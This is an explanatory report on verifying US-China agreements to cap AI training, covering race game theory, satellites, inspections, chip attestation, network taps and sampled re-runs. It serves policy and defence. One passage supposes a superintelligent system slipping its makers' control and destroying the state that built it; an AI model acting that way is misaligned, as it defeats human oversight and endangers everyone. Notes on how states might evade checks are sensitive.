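# Is research on verifying AI agreements worth funding whatever kind of AI race this is?

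## What is verification research, and what would make it a hedge?

Verification means checking that a party keeps its commitments, using evidence it cannot easily fake. Governments have done this for decades with nuclear weapons. Since about 2020, a small number of engineers, cryptographers and policy researchers have been working out how to do it for artificial intelligence.

Two governments might agree to ban undeclared training runs above a set amount of compute on their territory. Each would then need a way to detect a breach by the other. The other side could run the forbidden job in a data centre that inspectors already visit and declare it as something harmless, or it could use a building it never declared. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted an agreement of this type. A coalition led by the United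 States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, and verification is a key part of the draft because the parties distrust one another.

### What there is to check

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. During training, chips process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust those numbers, often for weeks. Running a model means using the finished file to answer questions or carry out tasks. "Compute" means both the chips and the operations they perform in training or running a model, where an operation is roughly one multiplication or addition.

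A treaty of this kind needs a compute threshold, the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. The strict caps on a training run in those four differ by up to a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month, at some 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each.

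Training also takes data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those in seconds, and an inspector can't count them. Chips come from very few places. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Big data centres are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Sites a tenth of that size are harder to identify because their cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's.

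That advantage may be shrinking. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that its recent frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and called this bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. A cap of 10^27 operations would not have restricted those models. Laboratories have started to discuss other measures, including pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the discussion but pointed out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Satellites also can't observe loss. Treaty drafts still mostly rely on counts of chips and operations.

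### Funding, installing, signing

People arguing about AI treaties often treat three decisions as one: whether to fund verification research, whether to install the resulting equipment, and whether to sign an agreement.

Verification research means inventing, building and testing ways to check compliance with AI agreements. Fist, Khan and colleagues say that none of the technology is mature and that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work in the field (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from the think tank Institute for Progress). One state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they put an ideal cluster for building prototypes at perhaps tens of millions. Research is separate from installing the checks in working data centres, whose owners worry about secrets and running costs, and from signing an agreement,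 a political act in which a state gives up some freedom to act.

Agreements, verification research and the equipment for it can each come about without the others. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how that would work, so the agreement has no stated means of verification. Research is going ahead without a treaty. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot in which the firm, which builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the field, re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Equipment can also arrive for commercial reasons. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that Nvidia's recent chips support confidential computing, which lets code work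 on private data without exposing it.

Research and installation can overlap. Fist and colleagues want a complete pilot data centre whose workloads outsiders could verify, which would be both. But one can support funding such a pilot, and funding intelligence agencies' attempts to defeat it, without supporting any particular treaty or a requirement that every data centre copy the pilot. Research also supplies only part of what a treaty needs. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish an agreement's technical mechanisms from its rules and from the institutions that settle disputes and punish violations, and laboratories can build only the mechanisms.

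### Three kinds of race

The value of the research depends on what the two governments want, which can be modeled with game theory. Each government either restrains itself or races, and each outcome gets a number for each government, with higher numbers for the outcomes it prefers.

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best but races if it expects the other to race. The payoffs below come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), with A's listed first in each cell.

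| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 10 by also restraining itself and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning neither side gains by changing course alone. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, and the only obstacle is their lack of confidence in each other.

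In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a nuclear example in which building weapons lowers a side's payoff by 1, and a side that builds alone can take 2 from its rival.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
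| A races | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Here each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end at −1 when they could have had 0 by holding back. Proof that B is holding back gives A no reason to do the same, because A then knows it can race unopposed.

A winner-take-all race is one where the first side to reach some capability gains lasting control and the others gain little. The term describes only the prize, so either table can apply to such a race. According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, would have to meet two conditions to be such a prize. It would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual one, and it would have to defeat existing deterrents, including nuclear weapons. In such a race, a government might also discover its rival's cheating too late.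 Normally it could respond by racing again, but that would not help if the rival had already gained a decisive lead through a breakout, which is a secret advance by a party that promised restraint.

All three descriptions have advocates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that breakout would be too easy for any arms control agreement to hold, and the commentator Hunter Ash wrote in 2026, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, but conclude that both states should still prefer not to race, because such a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

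Journalists tend to call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The evidence for the label is thin. As the news site The Decoder paraphrased them, the signatories wrote that every company and every country feels pressure not to slow down on its own. That is true in both tables, since a side that slows down alone gets the worst payoff in each. The tables differ in what a side would do if it were sure that the other had stopped, which the signatories' complaint doesn't address.

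*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the disagreement as a formula. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if the winner loses control of its AI, and p the chance of that happening. Mutual restraint counts as 0. Racing against a rival who holds back then yields (1 − p)W − pD, which falls below 0 once p exceeds W/(W + D). The game is a trust dilemma above that point and a prisoner's dilemma below it. The switch comes at a 10 per cent risk if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50 per cent if the two are equal in size. The formula does not include the harm of coming second. One reader objected that leaders who hope superintelligence will spare them ageing and death would value winning far more, which would raise the switching point.

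The kind of race depends partly on beliefs about risk. The US and Chinese governments may hold different beliefs, and an accident or a new leader could change either government's view. A funder deciding this year can't be sure which kind of race it is.

### Hedges and regret

A hedge is a measure chosen before one knows which of several assumptions about the future is true, with acceptable results under each. Suppose someone without a valid passport hears in March that an employer abroad may offer her a job in June, to start within days. A new passport takes weeks. If she applies now and the offer comes, she can go. If it never comes, she has lost the fee. The passport's option value is what being able to accept in June is worth to her, whether or not she does. Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances. Her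 regret is the fee if she applies and no offer comes, and the value of the job minus the fee if she doesn't apply and the offer comes.

The comparison fails in one respect, because verification research may well make a treaty more or less likely, whereas her passport doesn't affect whether the employer makes an offer.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement bases its case on option value, since society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

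*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the fullest general case for building capacity before deciding how to use it. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what such systems will do or how best to govern them, that AI's military uses mean it will end up under some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on information, secure channels for sharing it, and expertise. They would accept a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money spent on a given measure, because a 5 per cent chance of improving so large a transition is worth many times the cost.

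That last step assumes that, at worst, a measure is wasted. If a programme also has a small chance of making the transition go worse, the same huge stakes multiply that harm, and the expected value could be positive or negative. Winter and Bullock do warn governments about counterproductive measures, and they address the objection that regulators given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply by relying on elected oversight and leaving wider emergency powers off their list. Bullock (2026) also grants that people confident in the benefits of strict rules will think the strategy too weak, though he expects them to prefer it to the status quo.

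Their essay deals mainly with domestic capacity and does not argue for an AI treaty. It describes an international ban on frontier AI development as both unrealistic in the near future and a bad idea. Others have applied the reasoning to verification. Amodo uses the phrase "radical optionality" for its own aim, and Winter also co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers who want the two countries to explore mutually trusted research on checks. Fist and colleagues set stricter criteria for a low-regret policy. It must cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear, must not put cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, and must not create mechanisms that someone is likely to misuse.

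### Two answers, and four effects to weigh

On one view, verification research is worth funding in every kind of race because much of its value has nothing to do with treaties. Harack lists other uses: a company could prove that it deleted a client's data, a regulator could learn what went into a model without seizing it, and a buyer could confirm which model was answering. States might later use the same tools for arms control, and the other users would pay for the work in the meantime.

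The rival view is that the research is useful only if a treaty becomes politically possible, and that it does little to make one possible. Katzke and Futerman, who favour an agreement, still consider the lack of political will a more important barrier than the lack of technical means. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, an objection that verification tools can't remove. Diplomacy has been modest so far. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which falls far short of opening their data centres to each other.

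The broad case for funding depends heavily on whether commercial customers and treaty partners need the same thing. Harack himself partly doubts that they do. He says confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but its designers did not build it to withstand a determined great power, and a fuller system would take a few more years of research and policymaking. If customers pay only for the security that is easier to build, the broad case covers the work that least needs subsidy, and the value of the harder work still depends on politics.

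The research could matter in several ways, and their effects could conflict. First, it could enable an agreement. Fist and colleagues read the nuclear record as showing that states often won't enter a deal unless they can verify it, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that detailed proposals make talks more concrete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that the will for treaties might arise only later, in which case the tools would need to be ready by then. Second, the research could make an agreement last longer by exposing cheating while there is still time to respond and by clearing parties that rivals wrongly suspect. Third, it could be used without any agreement, by Harack's customers or by intelligence agencies watching a rival's data centres.

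The last channel is harm caused by the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concedes that work on its subject could serve as a guide for evaders, and that someone could use the mechanisms to do harm. Wasting the research budget would be a small loss. But if better checks would leave one side more exposed or overconfident in even one of the three races, the research, however cheap it looks, is a gamble on which race this is.

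## What can verifiers check today, and what remains to be built?

A government that wants to enforce a cap on AI training has to know what its rival's chips are doing, including any chips the rival hides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into four checks. The verifier must confirm that the other side has accurately reported its large computing jobs, that the models, data and code in those jobs follow the rules, that the known data centres run nothing else of importance, and that no unknown data centres exist. The first three checks mostly need people or equipment inside the data centre, but a verifier can work on the last from outside the country.

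### Watching from outside

National technical means, such as satellites, let a state observe a rival without its consent. They can show the location and rough size of large data centres, and satellite images expose little else. States already use these images, so this is the most mature method.

Satellite detection works only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit for satellites rests on one piece of open research, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units, and nothing visible sets it apart.

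Other records can narrow the search. Electricity records show a data centre's steady load day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and the verifier needs the utility's cooperation to see the records. Sales documents narrow the search further. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 per cent to particular facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

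That ceiling is high. At the speed assumed earlier, a million H100s in one place would reach the loosest cap in the treaty drafts, 10^27 operations, in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding even 100,000 would be difficult, but they don't rule it out. That many would reach a cap of 10^25 operations in three days.

People can report what satellites miss. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate "layers" of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. None of these three needs new technology, and each can contribute to all four checks. But nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A whistleblower might also disclose secrets unrelated to the treaty, so Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, non-public reporting channels.

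### Inspectors on site

If the rival admits inspectors, they can count its chips, check them for tampering and install cameras. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 digest of a longer survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, governments could start doing this almost immediately with current technology, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty's.

Inspection provides evidence that a site holds the declared number and type of chips. Inspectors also see what hardware the rival owns and how it has laid out and guarded the building. Inspection reveals little about what the chips are computing, because most chips that can run a model can also train one.

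The one exception is that inspectors can confirm that a chip is switched off and stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as their last resort for known data centres. If monitoring leaves doubt, the operator cuts the power. Inspectors could also visit chip factories and follow each new chip to its data centre. That looks feasible while so few companies make advanced chips, but it would not cover chips already in circulation.

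### Reports from the chips

Attestation means a signed report from a device about its identity, location or activity. To check location, several servers in known places send the chip a message and time the reply. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Combining several such limits narrows the location to a general region, but not to a building. The method doesn't show what the chip is computing. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could get past the security of current chips and fake the location, and wants better tamper-proofing first.

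Activity reports use the confidential computing features of recent Nvidia chips. The chip signs a statement identifying the code and model it has loaded, and an outsider can check the signature without seeing either. In principle this is the most precise method available, and Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error.

More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed the state of the field at a May 2026 meeting, which the research organisation FAR.AI describes in *AViD Workshop 2026*. Confidential computing is still far from ready for practical use in verification. It requires users to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including their handling of the secret keys. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei. Current versions also give limited protection against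 someone with physical access to the chip, and they are typically unsuitable for large-scale work with the biggest models, whose files fill several terabytes of memory.

### Power meters and memory tests

A verifier can also measure the chips from outside. Chips exchange far more data with one another during a large training run than during inference (running a finished model), and their power draw differs too. Sensors on the cables can therefore support a claim such as "this site is running inference and not a large training run".

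Sensors can also help a verifier check the operator's account of its computing. The verifier estimates the site's total computing from the power readings and compares it with the jobs the operator declared. If the estimate is much higher than the declared jobs can account for, the difference needs an explanation. The readings are coarse and reveal few secrets, which makes sensors attractive for use between rivals. But the measurements are still at an early stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* refers only to "initial work" on the power signatures of AI chips, and MIRI says that indirect methods are hard to make reliable against an operator who is trying to mislead the verifier.

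Memory tests check a narrower claim, that a machine has no spare room for a secret job. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a test in which the verifier fills the machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the answers. A machine that has discarded some of the data to make room cannot produce it on time. Filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours, so the site would lose some working time. The test reveals nothing about the operator's models. Amodo has run first experiments, but to Cankaya's knowledge nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

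### Tapping the network and re-running a sample

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps. Deutsche Börse's installation in Frankfurt has 60 devices that copy, timestamp and store trading traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya argues that verifiers could add taps to any AI data centre.

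Taps become much more useful in combination with recomputation, which means re-running a sample of the recorded work on trusted machines to see whether the declared result comes out. Cankaya's system overview, a working draft that invites engineers to find its mistakes, sets out a complete design. A single question to a chatbot would pass through it like this:

1. The operator puts a few hundred chips behind a boundary, so that all traffic with the outside passes through monitored cables. The question comes in and the model's answer goes out.
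2. The tap divides the traffic into segments and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the segment changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the segment from it.
3. The hashes go to the verifier. The operator receives the same hashes, recomputes them, and so confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each stretch of it contains.
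4. At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching traffic, the model and the settings to a sealed computer room inside the data centre. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the check outright.
5. In the sealed room, computers belonging to each side separately run the model on the same question and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also test the job against the treaty's rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
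6. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

This checks whether particular chips ran a particular model on a particular input and produced a particular output, a far more specific claim than a power meter can check. By design, the verifier learns only the hashes and the verdicts. The sealed room handles the operator's models and customer data, so a leak would be serious, and rivals may refuse the arrangement for that reason.

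Taps are already commercial products, and the problem of hashing traffic at full speed on simple hardware is mostly solved. Nobody has yet built a version of the filter that removes hidden messages from the traffic that would meet a treaty's needs, or tested the whole sealed room against a hostile state. The design also fails if data can get in or out without passing the tap, and there is no cheap way yet to prevent this across an entire data centre. No one has yet met Cankaya's targets, which are for the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install.

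Training is harder to verify than inference. Either the boundary would have to enclose the whole cluster, which may hold tens of thousands of chips, or the taps would have to handle the much faster connections between chips. Amodo is studying whether optical splitters work on those connections under realistic conditions.

### How many re-runs are enough?

Suppose the verifier re-runs 1 per cent of the recorded segments, chosen at random, and a violation fills 300 segments. Each of the 300 has a 99 per cent chance of not being sampled, so the chance that none of them is sampled is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The verifier therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the violation. If the violation fills only 30 segments, that chance falls to 26 per cent.

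If 1 per cent of an operator's records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. This holds whether the operator has a million records or a trillion.

Auditing a sample of records takes little computing. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) calculated how much would be needed to audit a service that handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word. Re-running 3,200 exchanges would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, and would use about one hundred-thousandth of the computing the service needs. A few dozen ordinary server processors might be enough. However, the calculation treats the 3,200 exchanges as independent, although they come from only 50 batches, so the true probability is lower if false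 records tend to fall in the same batch.

A fixed number of checks limits the *share* of a fleet's work that can be false, but treaty drafts cap an *amount* of computing, so larger fleets need more checks to enforce the same cap. If a fleet of 100,000 H100s passes 300 checks in a month, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the work was false. But 1 per cent of that fleet's monthly work is about 10^24 operations, which equals the strictest cap in the drafts. With 10,000 checks, the amount that could go undetected falls to about 3 × 10^22 operations.

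These figures all assume that the records are complete, that the operator cannot predict or influence the sample, and that a re-run always exposes a false record. Completeness matters most, because re-running the records cannot reveal a job that was left out of them, however many segments the verifier picks.

Checks can also produce false alarms. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest operator, 300 checks would produce about three false accusations. Cankaya's system overview warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, but that excusing every fault would help cheats. The value of sampling therefore depends on how exactly a re-run can reproduce the original.

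### When the same calculation gives different answers

AI chips round the result of each step, so the order of the steps can affect the final answer. For example, a chip that keeps only three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then loses the second 0.4 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. Real chips add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many users they are serving at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a test in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times, on settings that should have removed all randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

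Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates this noise. A model scores every possible next token, and the software adds random numbers to the scores before choosing the highest. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the choice almost exactly. When the verifier's token differs from the operator's, the verifier measures how far the operator's token scored below its own. The gap is small if the difference comes from honest rounding and larger if the operator used a different model.

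The tests used three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and collected about a million tokens for each set-up. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method could tell the true model from a copy that used less precise numbers within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guesswork. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

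In one case, with the 30-billion-parameter model and several types of hardware counted as honest, it could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the answers or a rare sampling error. It detected both reliably when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator. A second version compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations instead of the tokens, and snapshots from two tokens were enough to detect the coarser copy. But this version can't check how the software chose each token, and the operator has to save extra data while the model runs.

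Cankaya's paper on exact re-runs showed that they are often achievable in practice, provided the operator keeps the right records. Seven months earlier, Karvonen and colleagues had written that they rarely are. The verifier needs to know the type of chip, the exact model file, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among its chips, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. Only the last item changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per step. With all of this fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except in a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya found these programs only with certain compressed models.

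The verifier doesn't need the rival's chips to re-run a computation. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip. On the most complicated part of a small model, Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Exact matching makes the re-run a pass-or-fail test and removes most of the false alarms that rounding would cause.

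The largest gap in the evidence is that both sets of experiments covered only inference, while treaty drafts mostly cap training. Training involves more of the additions whose order varies from run to run. Developers can avoid such additions, as DeepSeek already does, but re-running a sample of a frontier training run with a hostile operator goes far beyond anything these experiments tested. Cankaya's imitation program also doesn't yet handle "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network for each token and include most frontier models. Inference checks could still help enforce a training cap indirectly, because a site whose verified inference accounts for all its capacity had no room for a secret training run.

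Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed room. They let the operator prove that a computation produced a given result without revealing the data, but they are slow. One system needed 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days at that rate, and conclude that the technique is impractical. Cankaya's system overview uses the same 803 seconds but is more hopeful, because it counts a single pass over the finished answer and proves only a sample of answers. On that basis, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could support a daily audit that rules out misreporting above 0.028 per cent. The speed may also improve. According to Anthropic's *frontier red team*, the company has made progress with a proof system called FlashProve. These proofs work on whole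 numbers, though, so they don't yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

### Two prototypes

Amodo is one of two companies bringing verification methods together. Its pilot combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, the successor to the H100. The company is working separately on hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory tests.

The other company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team (a group that plays the attacker) tries to defeat the equipment. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including the negative ones. This arrangement deserves as much attention as the hardware, because a company that designs its own test can leave out attacks it expects to succeed.

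Amodo's account of the two projects describes their designs but gives no results on how well either system works. Even a good result from Amodo's pilot wouldn't show that the system works at a larger scale, since the pilot uses one rack, which is smaller than the groups of a few hundred chips in Cankaya's design. Lucid's testbed addresses a different weakness, which is that the researchers played both the operator and the verifier in the exact re-runs and the main DiFR experiments. Lucid's red team plays an operator who wants the check to fail.

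### What the surveys conclude

Baker and colleagues, MIRI, Koopmanschap and Barten, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative have each published a survey judging the field as a whole. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates different kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort.

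| Survey | Ready or nearly ready | Still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, staff interviews, intelligence | Security features in chips, network taps, power sensors |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool AI resources | Rules on what data centres compute: "no" today, "yes" after five years |
| MIRI | Visits to count and inspect chips | Tamper-proof chips, telling training from inference, secure testing of models |
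| Koopmanschap and Barten | Tracking new chips, controlling known sites | Finding hidden sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s |

In the table, Koopmanschap and Barten look more optimistic than the rest about known data centres because they set an easier test. Their regime succeeds if nobody breaks the rules, and shutting a data centre down achieves that. Baker and colleagues want states to keep using their chips under supervision, and they expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. A treaty that allowed ordinary commercial AI to continue would have to pass this harder test.

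The disagreement over hidden sites is more serious. Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They still think states could verify rules on data centres within a few years. But if small sites are enough, a state could break the treaty using sites too small for satellites to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail there first. Harack and colleagues rely on intelligence to limit how much a state can leave out of its declarations. Neither survey shows that intelligence can find a few thousand chips in an ordinary building, and whether it can is not publicly known.

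The surveys also share authors and ideas. Aaron Scher of MIRI and Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute both contributed to the Oxford report. Scher co-wrote the paper behind MIRI's summary, and Brundage co-wrote the paper by Baker and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten take their regime for known sites largely from Scher's draft agreement. The four surveys agree that technical checks are achievable with more research, but because of this overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent conclusions would be.

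### New chips, or equipment for the old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether to focus on AI chips with built-in checks that both sides could trust or on equipment that attaches to existing chips.

Cankaya argues in the system overview that the field should give chips trusted by both sides a much lower priority. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. AI chips are among the most complex objects anyone makes, and researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide nearly undetectable changes in a chip. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore relies on its own computers and checks the other's output. Both sides need to trust only a few simple optical parts, such as a splitter, which is little more than two fused glass fibres. An inspector can examine a splitter under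 a microscope.

Harack and colleagues share many of these doubts. They point out that nobody can verify the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and that new security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. Equipment outside the chip could take as little as several months of focused work, and it could be made with older manufacturing methods that both sides oversee together. Harack and colleagues would still use the confidential computing features that some chips already have, alongside the outside equipment, so that a flaw in one system didn't ruin the other. Baker and colleagues also list chip security as a research topic, including a way to compare a finished chip with its published design, and MIRI calls secure chips a good target for early research.

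They also differ over where the audit should happen. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties build and guard a neutral data centre together, and that operators send encrypted data to it. Cankaya prefers a sealed room in each operator's building, so that confidential data never leaves the building, even encrypted. One shared site is easier to guard than dozens of rooms, but it requires states to send their most valuable files to a place they don't control.

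For data centres that a state has declared, the case for adding equipment looks stronger than the case for redesigning chips, because a new design would not change the 20 million chips already in use. But retrofitting still requires trust in the guards, cameras and sealed enclosures at every monitored site. The two approaches also overlap. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

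A tap can only monitor a building where someone has installed one, whereas a chip that securely reported its own location could show that someone had moved it. That would help with the hidden sites that worry Koopmanschap and Barten most, but only for chips built or modified to report their location.

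## How much verification is needed if both sides prefer mutual restraint?

No tool available today could prove that a rival has no hidden training run. Whether this rules out an agreement depends on how sure each government has to be before it holds back. Katzke and Futerman argue that in a race to superintelligence, a government could hold back despite serious doubts, because racing would be so dangerous even for the winner.

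### Why both sides might prefer restraint

Katzke and Futerman see three dangers in a race. All three follow from beliefs already held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

The most immediate danger is war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the other side's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. Tight secrecy wouldn't remove this danger, because a project of that size is hard to hide. If security is weak, the rival can steal the results and keep up. The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a great power's army could also destroy the state that built it, and to get that far ahead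 it would have to improve faster than its makers could develop ways to control it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of a controllable system could use it to overpower their own country's institutions.

Each danger lowers the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff falls below the payoff from mutual restraint, the game is a trust dilemma, and verification only has to give each state enough confidence that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still do this. They suggest that its main role may be to create some initial trust, which would then grow as each state watched the other comply.

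Some AI executives say they prefer mutual restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Executives can say this without committing to anything, though, and governments may have different preferences.

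### How sure is sure enough?

Let a be a government's payoff if both sides restrain themselves, b its payoff if it races alone, c if both race, and d if it restrains itself alone. Let p be the probability, in its own estimate, that the rival is restraining itself. Restraint then yields pa + (1 − p)d on average, and racing yields pb + (1 − p)c. Restraint is at least as good when

p ≥ (c − d) / ((a − b) + (c − d)).

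Here c − d is what the government loses by holding back when its rival races, and a − b is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back. With payoffs (a, b, c, d) of (10, 8, 3, 1), the threshold is 2/(2 + 2), or 50 per cent. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 8, the threshold falls to 2/(6 + 2), or 25 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, (10, 2, 1, 0), give about 11 per cent. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what governments would gain or lose.

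The threshold doesn't always fall as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, although Katzke and Futerman say it does. The gap is 7 points in both examples with c = 3, yet one threshold is twice the other. The threshold depends on how attractive it is to race alone and how bad it is to be the only one holding back.

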